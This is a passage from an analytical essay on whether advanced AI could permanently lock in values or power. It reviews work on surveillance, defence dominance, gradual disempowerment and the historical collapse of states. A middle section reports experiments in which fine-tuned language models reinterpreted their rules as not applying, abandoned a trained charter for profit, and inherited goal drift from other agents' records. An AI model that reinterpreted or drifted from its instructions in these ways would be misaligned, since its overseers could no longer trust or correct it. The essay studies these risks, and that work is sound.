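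They also say their claim would fail if everyone who reflects freely for long enough reaches much the same conclusions, for instance because there are moral facts to discover. An institution that allowed such reflection would then end up with those conclusions whatever its founders wanted. Only institutions that refused to reflect could keep any of a wide variety of goals.

### Surviving disasters and opponents

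Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance this century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. If that risk stayed constant, humanity would have about a 37 percent chance of avoiding both for a million years. The institution would therefore have to withstand such disasters better than humanity can.

They argue that an order run by AI systems could survive natural disasters. AI systems don't catch biological diseases. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks the sun for years, and AI systems could live through that on nuclear power or stored energy. Even the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, the largest to hit the Earth in the past 100 million years, did most of its worldwide damage through the atmosphere.

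The ageing sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years, so an institution would need to settle other solar systems to last longer. Its colonies might be too far apart to govern one another, but they could still pursue the same goals if each carried the same error-corrected record and an agreed procedure for resolving differences.

Human opponents are a different problem because they can plan. Here Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that the institution starts with uncontested economic and military dominance, and ask only whether it could keep that dominance. AI systems would do all the essential work, so a strike or a mutiny would achieve nothing, and opponents would have to do active harm.

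The institution would therefore need to prevent anyone else from acquiring weapons powerful enough to threaten it. It would also need to control who left its territory, because people who settled an ungoverned part of space could eventually build a rival power. It might have little reason to censor ideas, since people who disagreed with it couldn't remove it. But if an argument could corrupt the AI systems, the institution might have to suppress it everywhere.

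As an extreme case, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider assigning a loyal AI to watch every person all the time. They note that hardware with about the computing power of a human brain rented for around $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $88,000 per person per year, or $700 trillion in total. That was roughly seven times the output of the world economy, so the cost would have to fall a long way before such surveillance was feasible.

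They report that the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. The bill would be about $2 trillion after ten years at the fastest rate, but still about $19 trillion after twenty years at the slowest. They also expect AI to make the world much richer and doubt that the institution would need to watch people this closely.

Their main doubt about dominance concerns cybersecurity. If power is highly centralised, a single hack might do worldwide damage that a more divided world might contain. Using one thoroughly tested AI design everywhere would make loyalty easier to check, but an attacker who found one flaw could exploit it everywhere.

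### How confident are they?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman write that storing the goals and preventing outside disruption "seem solid". They are less sure about loyalty and drift. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they have no argument that identifies and rules out every possible source of drift. Even so, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

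Their confidence also falls as the timescale grows, from millions of years of stagnation on Earth to a trillion years of stability, which they give at least a 20 percent chance of being feasible.

Alien civilisations are the most important exception, because one might be stronger than the institution when they first meet. In the models that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider best, any such meeting is probably billions of years away. Usable resources will also run out eventually. The universe is only about 13 billion years old, and scientists have studied it for just a few hundred years, so nobody can be sure how it will behave over the next trillion years.

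The estimate for loyalty and drift seems too confident for the longest periods. If the institution's goals had the same chance of drifting beyond repair every year, that chance would have to be below about 7 in 10 million for the goals to have even a 50 percent chance of lasting a million years. For a trillion years, it would have to be a million times smaller. No test could measure such a small risk directly, so the founders would have to rely on understanding how their AI works.

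An institution that stopped changing might last longer than this calculation suggests. After long enough, it would rarely encounter anything new, so its annual risk of drift would fall. Stagnation therefore makes the argument much stronger, but most founders would probably consider it a serious drawback.

### Do trained models keep their values?

When *AGI and Lock-in* came out in 2022, there was little direct evidence about how the values of AI systems change. Researchers have since studied this in language models. A model first learns from a huge body of text, and developers then fine-tune it by training it further on smaller sets of examples or rewards. If later training can undo what a model learned earlier, storing its goals perfectly won't be enough to preserve them.

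The closest test comes from Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They trained a model on about 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of documents about a fictional charter for dispatching trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time.

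The second model could still recite the charter's clauses, and in conversation it endorsed them about as often as the first model did. In a related experiment, Baines and colleagues trained another model with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Its reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word before it chose the profitable option anyway. An institution that checked only whether its AI remembered and endorsed the charter would have noticed nothing wrong.

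In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found behavior close to reinterpretation when they taught a small model a constitution with five rules, then rewarded it for breaking one of them. The model learned to break the rule nearly as often as the same model without the constitution. In 92 percent of the answers that broke the rule, it first reasoned that its rules did not apply, compared with 34 percent for the model without the constitution.

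Khursheed and colleagues conclude that the character they had trained into the model with the constitution partly persists outside the behaviour that the new training rewards. The model's rate of lying on an honesty test barely rose, for example, while the other model's went up.

Other studies have found more persistence. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained models on documents about the company's constitution, which describes the character its Claude models should have. The models behaved better in staged ethical dilemmas, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. But that later training also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction. The researchers don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating.

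A model's earliest training can also have lasting effects. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a model that had seen extra text about well-behaved AI in its first stage of training gave misaligned answers 9 percent of the time after fine-tuning. A comparison model with the same fine-tuning did so 34 percent of the time.

The best evidence that values can resist opposing pressure comes from an OpenAI paper, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The researchers rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and caution, then trained it to give bad medical advice. Its behaviour got worse, but less than a comparison model's did. The researchers say further work is needed to find out why. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants stable values, but resisting harmful training for a short time is much easier than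 never changing.

According to *Value Drifts* (2025), a model gets most of its values from supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example answers. Later training on which answers people prefer changed those values little.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models a leaning towards the opinions of one group, such as Democrats or Republicans, then tried to remove it with balanced data. A second round of supervised fine-tuning removed the leaning, but training the model to favour one answer over another left it mostly in place. With some sequences of methods, no mixture of data could remove certain leanings.

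A model's earlier leaning left traces even after training had reversed it. When Liu and colleagues altered the models' weights again, those that had switched sides during training were easier to flip than those that had held the same view throughout. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) offers a mathematical account of why alignment is often fragile. It divides each change into a "driving force" from the new data and a "rebound force" that depends on the model's current alignment and on how narrow its range of likely outputs is.

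The institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine would control its own training and wouldn't knowingly reward its AI systems for disloyalty. It might do so by accident, and in the charter experiment 164 examples were enough. But the institution would also have a copy of the original, which the models in these experiments could not consult.

A small-scale result suggests that going back to the original experience can greatly help a system keep a rule it has learned. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), simulated learners acquired a rule of conduct, then trained in a setting that pushed them to break it. Networks that no longer had access to their earlier experience went from almost never breaking the rule to breaking it more than 99 percent of the time. When the system replayed all of that experience, the chance of a violation stayed at or below 0.01 percent. This evidence covers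 only simple learners whose designers knew exactly what to replay.

### When the original relies on a drifted record

An AI whose weights stay exactly as the founders left them still has to learn about the present from others. If systems that have already drifted brief it, it may make bad decisions.

Researchers have seen behaviour change in this way. An early *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift found that every AI agent tested tended to drift further from its instructions when it had to adapt under pressure over a long task. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), models that never acted unsafely without a memory sometimes did once they could draw on stored experience. This can happen without anyone intending it. *SEABench* (2026), a test for agents that update themselves, starts from the concern that an agent may become unsafe simply by trying to do its tasks well or please its users.

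In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues studied what happens when one agent takes over from another. They asked models to run a simulated investment fund for profit while messages pressed them to reduce emissions instead. Over 30 steps, every model except the weaker GPT-4o-mini stuck to the profit goal almost perfectly. The researchers then gave the other models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from that goal, and asked them to continue. Several kept drifting, although their instructions were still to maximise profit. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the experiments.

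This is a problem for the plan to consult the original, because a fresh copy can pick up drift from its predecessor's records. Briefing several copies in different ways, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest, would help if the institution had independent sources of information, but would help less if every source came from systems that had drifted in the same direction. GPT-5.1's success suggests that better models may resist this kind of influence, though the test was very short, covering only ten further steps in a trading game.

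Replacing old models with new ones could also pass drift on. Liu and colleagues had models with political, religious or educational leanings answer ordinary questions, including mathematics problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up the leanings even though the training data contained no explicit questions about opinions. An AI might pass on its loyalty to its successors in the same way, but it could also pass on disloyalty through work that looked harmless.

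None of these researchers was trying to build the most stable system possible, and none had the resources of a world government. Their results are therefore better evidence of what happens by default than of what is feasible. But they make it hard to believe that an AI would keep its founders' goals just because it had a perfect copy of them.

But drift wouldn't necessarily give anyone else a say. If all the AI systems slowly reinterpreted the founding charter in the same way, they could go on controlling weapons and travel while pursuing something the founders never wanted. If their interpretations diverged, they might turn against one another, and the institution could lose the dominance that everything else depends on.

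## How the future could close without a single ruler

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine an institution that must dominate the world before it can lock anything in. In his Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that the course of civilisation could become fixed without a conqueror. Other researchers describe how this could happen without anyone intending it. If either argument is right, lock-in doesn't require dominance, and more depends on whether the outcome would be permanent.

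MacAskill argues that civilisation might stop changing, even though it has always been in flux. He is answering the objection that constant change makes anything we do now unlikely to matter for long. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always leaves the ball in one slot. The comparison shows only that flux can end. To argue that it might, he goes through the causes of past change and explains how technology could remove them.

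### What keeps history moving

Death removes even the most entrenched rulers, and their successors want different things. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Medicine that stopped ageing would also let the same people stay in power. It would give them a selfish reason to secure the far future, since they would expect to live in it. This applies to the members of a senate or a class of landowners as well as to a dictator.

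Each generation also differs from the one before. MacAskill expects most minds created after AGI to be AI systems with preferences chosen by their makers, and he thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then create a population that sincerely supported the regime, whether or not that support counted as a free choice. But a society without a dictator could become just as fixed. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better views take their place. If moral progress works the same way, a generation might unintentionally end it by making its successors agree with it.

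People might also make their own beliefs and preferences permanent. A religious zealot could make himself so certain of his faith that no evidence would ever change his mind, and social pressure might spread the practice well beyond zealots. Some preferences would last because the people who hold them want to keep them. For example, someone who chooses to obey a religious teacher, and to keep wanting to obey, has no motive left to reverse the choice.

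New technology has often upset established powers. MacAskill argues that such upsets would stop at technological maturity, when nearly everything that can be invented has been, and would become rarer well before then as fewer discoveries remained.

Rival countries could also bind themselves by treaty. Each would build its police and military AI to obey the treaty, much as a single state might use AI to enforce a constitution, and each would need a way to check the other's systems. MacAskill thinks both sides might want such a treaty because it would spare them a war. He adds that a desirable treaty would not necessarily be permanent. A permanent one would lock in whatever the two governments wanted when they signed it, even though neither had defeated the other.

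### Dividing up the stars

Conquest is another source of change, and it could end if defenders gained a lasting advantage. Under "defence dominance", holding territory takes far less effort and fewer resources than seizing it. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways to beat them. At technological maturity, no new weapons would be left to invent. If defenders had the advantage at that point, they would keep it, and many separate groups could hold what they had indefinitely.

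MacAskill thinks this could plausibly happen once people or their machines settle other star systems. The final distribution of star systems would then depend heavily on the first, even though owners could later trade them or give them away. If the rule were "finders keepers", the groups with the most power when settlement began would hold nearly all resources from then on. An auction would favour whoever was richest, and a carefully designed formula might still be a bad one.

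This could happen sooner than it seems. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each spacecraft could carry an AGI and tiny robots that would build an industrial base on arrival.

Nobody can yet test whether star systems would be so easy to defend. Even if they were, a star system with fixed borders could change inside as much as any country has, if its people died, raised children unlike themselves and changed their minds. Defence dominance would settle who owned each system, but locking in how the owners used it would take something like immortality or designed minds.

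A reader of MacAskill's summary of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asked what would happen if several immortal institutions with conflicting values fought one another indefinitely. Natural selection might then keep changing which values survived, and the future would be no more settled than the evolution of life on Earth. This objection seems strong unless defence dominance makes the fighting pointless.

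### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime could make its power permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can be fairly sure of staying in power for 10 years, but no longer. They use that time to make another 20 years very likely, then use those 20 years to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Some arithmetic shows why it matters whether the risk keeps falling. If a regime has a 10 percent chance of falling in every period, its chance of surviving *n* periods is 0.9ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. Now suppose that the chance of falling halves each time, to 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The regime's chance of lasting for ever is

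0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81.

Most of the danger comes early. A regime that gets through the first four periods has about a 99 percent chance of never falling.

Whether it can last for ever depends on how the risk falls:

| Chance of falling in each period | Survives 10 periods | Survives 100 | Survives 1,000 | Survives for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 | 0 |
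| Halves each period | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Halves, but never drops below 0.1% | 81% | 74% | 30% | 0 |
| 10% divided by the number of the period (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% …) | 74% | 59% | 47% | 0 |

In the third row, a small risk that the regime can never remove is enough to bring it down eventually. In the last row, the risk shrinks towards zero, but the regime is still certain to fall because the risks add up to infinity. A regime has a chance of lasting forever only if its risks have a finite total.

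The main assumption behind the 81 percent figure is that the regime keeps improving its security faster than new threats appear. Opponents may improve too, and each round of improvement may be harder than the last. The starting risk also matters. If it were 50 percent and halved each period, the chance of lasting for ever would be only 29 percent. In MacAskill's own example the periods double in length, so the risk per year would have to fall to about a quarter of its previous level each time for the risk per period to halve. That is more demanding than the table, but 17 such periods would cover 1.3 million years.

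The idea applies to more than governments. MacAskill suggests that the whole world might first commit only to some minimal moral rules, which could then lead to stricter ones. The point of no return might therefore come long before anyone has the technology for permanent lock-in, and he thinks someone may already be able to start the process. The same process could also have good results. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, he proposes that a short period of collective reflection could secure a longer one.

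Forecasting would be a secondary factor in this kind of lock-in. MacAskill expects advanced AI to model complex systems more precisely and predict further ahead, so people in power would be much less likely to lose control by mistake. They could also predict and manage almost any flood, drought or disease. Better forecasts would lower the percentages in the table even if they were imperfect, because an unforeseen event would matter only if it was large enough to bring the regime down.

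### How much might this century settle?

MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. This is a judgement, and he says he is not confident that the events he describes will happen. Even if he is right, the typical spread of outcomes would narrow by only about 18 percent, because that spread is the square root of the variance.

His reasons are partly about timing. When he wrote the essay, forecasts on the platform Metaculus put the chance of AGI, on one definition, at 77 percent by 2045 and 90 percent by 2100. He thought there was a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast AI progress, would begin within ten years. He also expects it to leave one country or alliance far ahead of the rest, so the estimate rests partly on routes with a conqueror.

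He also argues that people who get the chance to entrench their values usually take it. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade that killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect, and Stalin and Pol Pot purged their opponents. Someone who feared that fascists would take over later might even think it reckless to give up such a chance. These examples are good evidence that rulers try to entrench themselves but much weaker evidence that they succeed, since Pol Pot's Khmer Rouge lost power within four years of taking it.

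### When nobody intends the result

People might also lose their influence without anyone setting out to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today largely because they need people to function. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but Kulveit and colleagues think the systems' dependence on human work and thought matters even more. We rarely notice this dependence because we have never seen a society that didn't need people.

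Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues noted that labour had received about 60 percent of US national income for over a century. If AI can do nearly all work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on human workers or close human oversight will lose out to those that don't. People will also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which will speed up the change.

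At first, people might be richer than ever while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until some people could no longer afford to live.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and those people can refuse to cooperate. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI for policing would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its people. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for taxing AI before governments lose the incentive to do so. But it wrongly claims that most citizens of states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live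 in abject poverty. Both monarchies spend heavily on their citizens but give them little political power, so they are better examples of relative disempowerment than of absolute disempowerment.

Norway is a partial counterexample, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But it still needs its workers, unlike a fully automated state.

Culture has depended on people too. Ideas that badly harmed the communities that held them tended to die out with those communities, but AI systems could create ideas and pass them to one another without relying on people. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. News stories and social media posts about Sydney became part of the text that later models learned from, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour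 in another company's model.

The old check on culture was always harsh. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, said the Cathars' rejection of sex and violence helped make them uncompetitive. MacAskill uses the same group as an example of a purge.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the state to correct an unhealthy economy may only move the problem from the economy to the state. If the government supports people who have lost their wages, they will rely on its payments, and it will no longer need their taxes. Duvenaud adds that people with no other income would have to compete politically for a share of those payments. With so much free time and so much at stake, they might protest so effectively that governments would feel they had to restrict them.

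### Everyone, or only most people?

Tom Davidson, who has written for Forethought about how a small group could use AI to seize power, raises several objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. People own the capital, so if human wages disappear and AI systems earn nothing, all income will go to human owners. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated among business owners, executives and officials. He guesses that if developers solve alignment, the chance that all humans will still lose power is about a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration of power or of a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

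In the comments, Kulveit answers that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that nominal ownership can mean very little. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the King's name, but he has hardly any say in how the government spends it. Another commenter objects that British kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne in a revolution.

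Another of Duvenaud's examples, which Rob Wiblin includes in his highlights from the interview, is the English aristocracy. Aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. This example fits the argument better, although the people who overtook the aristocrats were human too. Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans wouldn't keep collecting a small share of the machine economy's income forever.

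Davidson also doubts that leaders would let themselves lose power. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and truthful AI advisers would warn the people in charge. Kulveit replies that an institution's AI would serve the institution, which is often less responsive to its leaders than it looks. If the US government's AI served the state as a whole, officials might merely approve its decisions, but if it served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals.

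Davidson makes the best case he can against his own view by imagining about 20 leading AI companies spread across several rival blocs that struggle to act together. Each bloc wants its own AI to inspect the others' before it signs an agreement, but none will let a rival's unverified AI look through its secrets, so no inspection takes place. MacAskill's treaties would face the same difficulty. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected but still thought such large changes unlikely.

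The dispute about elites may matter less to most people than it seems. If Davidson is right, a few thousand owners and officials keep their power while everyone else loses theirs, and that could still lead to lock-in.

### Could people take their influence back?

A loss of influence is lock-in only if it is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible", but their argument that it could happen is stronger than their argument that nobody could undo it.

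When people hand decisions to AI, the important question is whether they could take those decisions back. Delegation alone doesn't show a loss of either kind, since people delegate to doctors and lawyers all the time and can dismiss them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems, and Davidson thinks refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake.

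People might still be able to keep the future open by voting. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI agents, points out that humans will be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. Duvenaud expects elections to continue but to decide less. He expects politicians to promise to protect jobs and keep humans in charge, then find that they can't do so without falling behind other countries.

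Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one leave out conflict. He says they include feedback that worsens the problem but not feedback that slows it, such as strikes, political movements and changes in public opinion. He expects the prospect of very advanced AI to provoke social upheaval before the technology arrives, which could reverse or redirect the trend. He overstates the omission a little, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and resist. But they mostly discuss competing incentives and say little about what organised resistance might achieve.

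The timing of that resistance would matter. Davidson argues that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI's help. But strikes and tax revolts work only while someone needs the workers or taxpayers, so people would lose leverage as the problem became clearer. They may have some time, since *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that workers will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone.

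Duvenaud thinks the most likely outcome is that people slowly lose control of the state, and then a coup or an AI takeover happens quickly, before the gradual process is complete. In that case, gradual disempowerment would make dominance easier to achieve instead of making it unnecessary.

The future could close this way without anyone foreseeing it, but forecasting could speed up the process. Companies would hand decisions to AI partly because it predicted markets better than people did, and a government might predict protests well enough to prevent them. Forecasting could also help people resist. Kulveit and colleagues recommend investing in tools such as conditional prediction markets, where people bet on what would happen if a policy were adopted.

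Duvenaud says the biggest reason for hope is AI systems that give ordinary people good forecasts and advice. But he worries that everyone may see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as with a world war. He also worries that governments may keep the best AI for themselves, leaving citizens with versions that won't help them organise against the state.

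## The case that no order lasts

Many rulers have wanted to settle the future for good, and none has managed it. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, when Germany lost the Second World War. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their local allies conquered it. One might therefore expect an order run by AI to fail too, which is an objection to permanence, the fourth link in the chain.

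Hanson has criticised the idea of lock-in for years, but he doesn't claim that no order lasts. He thinks nobody has shown how AI would freeze a society's values, and he worries that a world government might freeze them.

### Immortal things can still change

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argued that AI makes lock-in possible partly because software never has to die. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that immortality produces neither a takeover nor stable values. Until recently, people thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete all the time. Humans change their values well before they die. Anyone who wants to lock in a set of values must therefore both keep them stable and impose them on everyone else. Hanson thinks only Bostrom's fast takeoff scenario comes close to this, and he doubts it will happen.

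This is a good reply to arguments that rest on immortality alone, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman rely on loyal AI systems that an institution can test and reset.

Hanson also points out in *Will World Government Rot?* that software rots. Programmers keep adding features and adapting a program to new hardware, until parts that were once separate depend on one another. Each further change then takes more work, and eventually someone rewrites the program from scratch. But a program that nobody alters doesn't decay in this way. Rot is therefore a bigger danger for an institution that keeps adapting than for one that stops, which fits Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's view that stagnation makes stability easier.

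Hanson sees the same pattern in legal systems, firms and empires. Older firms grow more slowly, for example, and industries with a few firms innovate much less than industries with many. He asks, without claiming to know, whether global governance is more like an open industry, which keeps renewing itself, or a single ageing organism.

Even if a world government rotted, it might not fall. Hanson notes that a firm's chance of dying doesn't seem to depend on its age, although its growth does. Rot often ends because customers switch to a new program or a younger firm takes over the market. A world government would have no competitor to replace it, so it could be badly run for a very long time.

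### Competition and cultural drift

In his review, Hanson separates two processes that he thinks MacAskill mixes up. A single power might take over and stop anyone from departing from its values, or competition among many groups might gradually make the fittest values the most common. Hanson accepts that competition could make values converge in the long run, but he guesses that they would converge much faster if central powers regulated it.

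MacAskill proposes a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity would debate what to value before doing anything irreversible. Hanson's main complaint is that a power strong enough to protect this debate and hold back competing nations could also lock in its own values, a risk he thinks MacAskill overlooks.

Hanson argued in 2018 that human cultures can already take on a very wide range of values, so he saw no reason to worry more about new AI systems with new values than about new people with new values. On this view, values normally drift over the course of history, so a fixed set would be an exception.

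More recently, he has focused on what he calls cultural drift, the subject of the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. Cultures adapt when many societies compete and the less successful ones lose out. With less competition, harmful habits can spread uncorrected. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson suggests that weak governments may have been a big reason for so much competition in the past, and that stronger ones could let cultures drift further into dysfunction.

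He applies this to the whole world in *Beware Competent World Govt*. Existing forms of government seem to become less competent or accountable as they grow, so a world government of that kind "probably wouldn't last long". Hanson also invented futarchy, in which voters choose the goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. But he fears that a world futarchy meant to preserve itself and please its residents might be very good at stopping rivals from emerging, while its population lived comfortably but dwindled towards extinction.

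Hanson's expectation that a world government would soon collapse therefore depends on that government being incompetent. Futarchy is supposed to remove that weakness by forecasting the effects of policies better than officials can, and a superintelligence might do the same. In that case, better forecasting would make a world government more likely to be permanent.

### Karnofsky's "weak point"

Karnofsky called lock-in a weak point of his "most important century" series because he had given it so little support. He described his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy", backed only by some informal notes by Riedel and not by an in-depth technical report. *AGI and Lock-in*, which Riedel co-wrote, later provided much of the missing support.

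Karnofsky lists several sources of change that technology could weaken: people die and new generations replace them, governments can't watch everything, and natural events disrupt societies. He adds that most governments today don't try to keep society as it is, because voters expect them to improve it. If technology eventually left little to improve, a government might decide to prevent further change.

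Karnofsky was less sure that technology would end competition between societies. As Hanson had objected, a government with complete control at home could still face attack from abroad. Karnofsky suggested three ways this competition might end. The first developer of very advanced AI might turn a lead of a few months into the equivalent of several centuries of progress. The major powers might agree to divide up the galaxy, or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack.

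Assadi arrived at nearly the same list: a world government, strong coordination between states, or a strong advantage for defenders. He finds it hard to see how humanity could stop competition from shaping its future without at least one of them. Whether an order can last is therefore tied to whether anyone can dominate. Someone who thinks that no one will dominate, that treaties will fail and that attackers will keep getting past defenses has good reason to expect continued change.

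Karnofsky still concluded that lock-in was a serious possibility, though he was "far from confident" in his reasoning. He thought most of his larger argument would hold without it. If advanced AI arrives this century and the future stays open afterwards, this century could still be humanity's last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very different. He thought a more worrying weak point was whether advanced AI would transform the world quickly, or even very much.

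### Four causes of collapse

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman respond to the historical objection. They sort the reasons past governments fell or changed into four groups and argue that each might stop applying.

The first threat to a lasting order is foreign intervention. Outsiders can invade a state, but they can also unsettle it without fighting. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then took them up again after a US fleet arrived in 1853. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system because people in other countries were so obviously richer and happier.

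A world government would face no foreign threats. None has ever existed, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that the technology to run one is fairly new, so its absence so far is weak evidence about the future. Japan's policy supports them a little, because it held until outsiders came. But the policy covered only one kind of weapon, and Japan was never wholly cut off.

Rulers also grow old and die. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. In a 2005 post for Econlib, he wrote that totalitarian states fall dangerously behind their rivals if they shut out the rest of the world, but if they don't, their future leaders encounter demoralising ideas. He concluded that the great dangers are any technology that helps to solve the problem of succession and any political movement towards world government.

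Anders Sandberg, who has studied how long dictators stay in power, estimates that the average dictator would rule for only four more years if nobody aged. He explains that few dictators die of natural causes because the dangerous people around them bring most of them down.

Caplan and Sandberg could both be right, because Caplan is asking what changes a regime's ideology and Sandberg how long one person keeps power. A regime can outlive its leader and still change direction, as China did after Mao. *When Dictators Die* (2016), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, found that 11 of the world's 55 dictators were 69 or older, and predicted that their deaths would probably leave their systems in place. That suggests a dictator's death is unlikely to end the dictatorship, but it doesn't conflict with Caplan's claim that new leaders bring new ideas.

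An average can also hide the cases that matter most for lock-in. If ending ageing let 2 percent of dictators rule for an extra 200 years and made no difference to the others, the average gain would be just four years.

Dictators may already be getting harder to remove. Jacob Nyrup of the University of Oslo reports that their average age has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while democratic leaders still average about 55. Better medicine might explain this, but so might better strategies for staying in power.

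Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman answer that medicine might end ageing altogether, and that AI systems wouldn't need to die even if it didn't.

The third cause is new technology that favours new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and encouraged hierarchy, which people probably came to accept. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect such changes to end at technological maturity. The changes might end sooner under a dominant institution, because an invention would be unlikely to help a powerless group enough to overthrow it.

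This answer works better for farming than for printing. Protestantism gained ground partly because rulers converted to it, so no one had to overthrow them. To prevent conversion, an institution would need AI systems that no new argument could persuade, or the power to keep persuasive arguments from reaching them.

The last cause is internal revolt. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that loyal AI would rule out revolts in which soldiers or police join the rebels or stand aside. They also argue that a large enough difference in power would rule out revolts in which the rebels win despite opposition from the state's supporters.

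These answers show that the old causes of collapse are not inevitable. But two of them depend heavily on the assumption that the AI systems cannot change their allegiance. If they could, conversion and mutiny would both be possible again, and the systems that mutinied would be the ones running everything.

### What past states can tell us

In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer and colleagues studied how long states last, using methods normally used to study human deaths. They covered 324 pre-modern states across five millennia. A state's risk of ending rose over about its first 200 years and then levelled off, which allowed some states to survive for millennia.

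MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" depends on a risk that keeps shrinking, not one that levels off. If the risk of a state ending settled at 0.5 percent a year, about one state in 150 would last another thousand years, and practically none would last ten thousand.

Sceptics can also use the study to answer the claim that a world without foreign rivals would be safe for its rulers. In Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, the archaeologist Timothy Kohler explains that droughts and other outside shocks are often just triggers, and that their effect depends on conditions inside a society. If states weaken from within, removing their enemies eliminates only some of the triggers.

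In the University of Exeter's announcement of the study, Scheffer warns that modern societies can't expect to be immune to the old mechanisms, and that perceived unfairness and scarcity can still lead to discontent and violence. According to the announcement, the societies that survived crises and lasted much longer had to reinvent themselves, so their survival is poor evidence that anyone can keep a society's values fixed.

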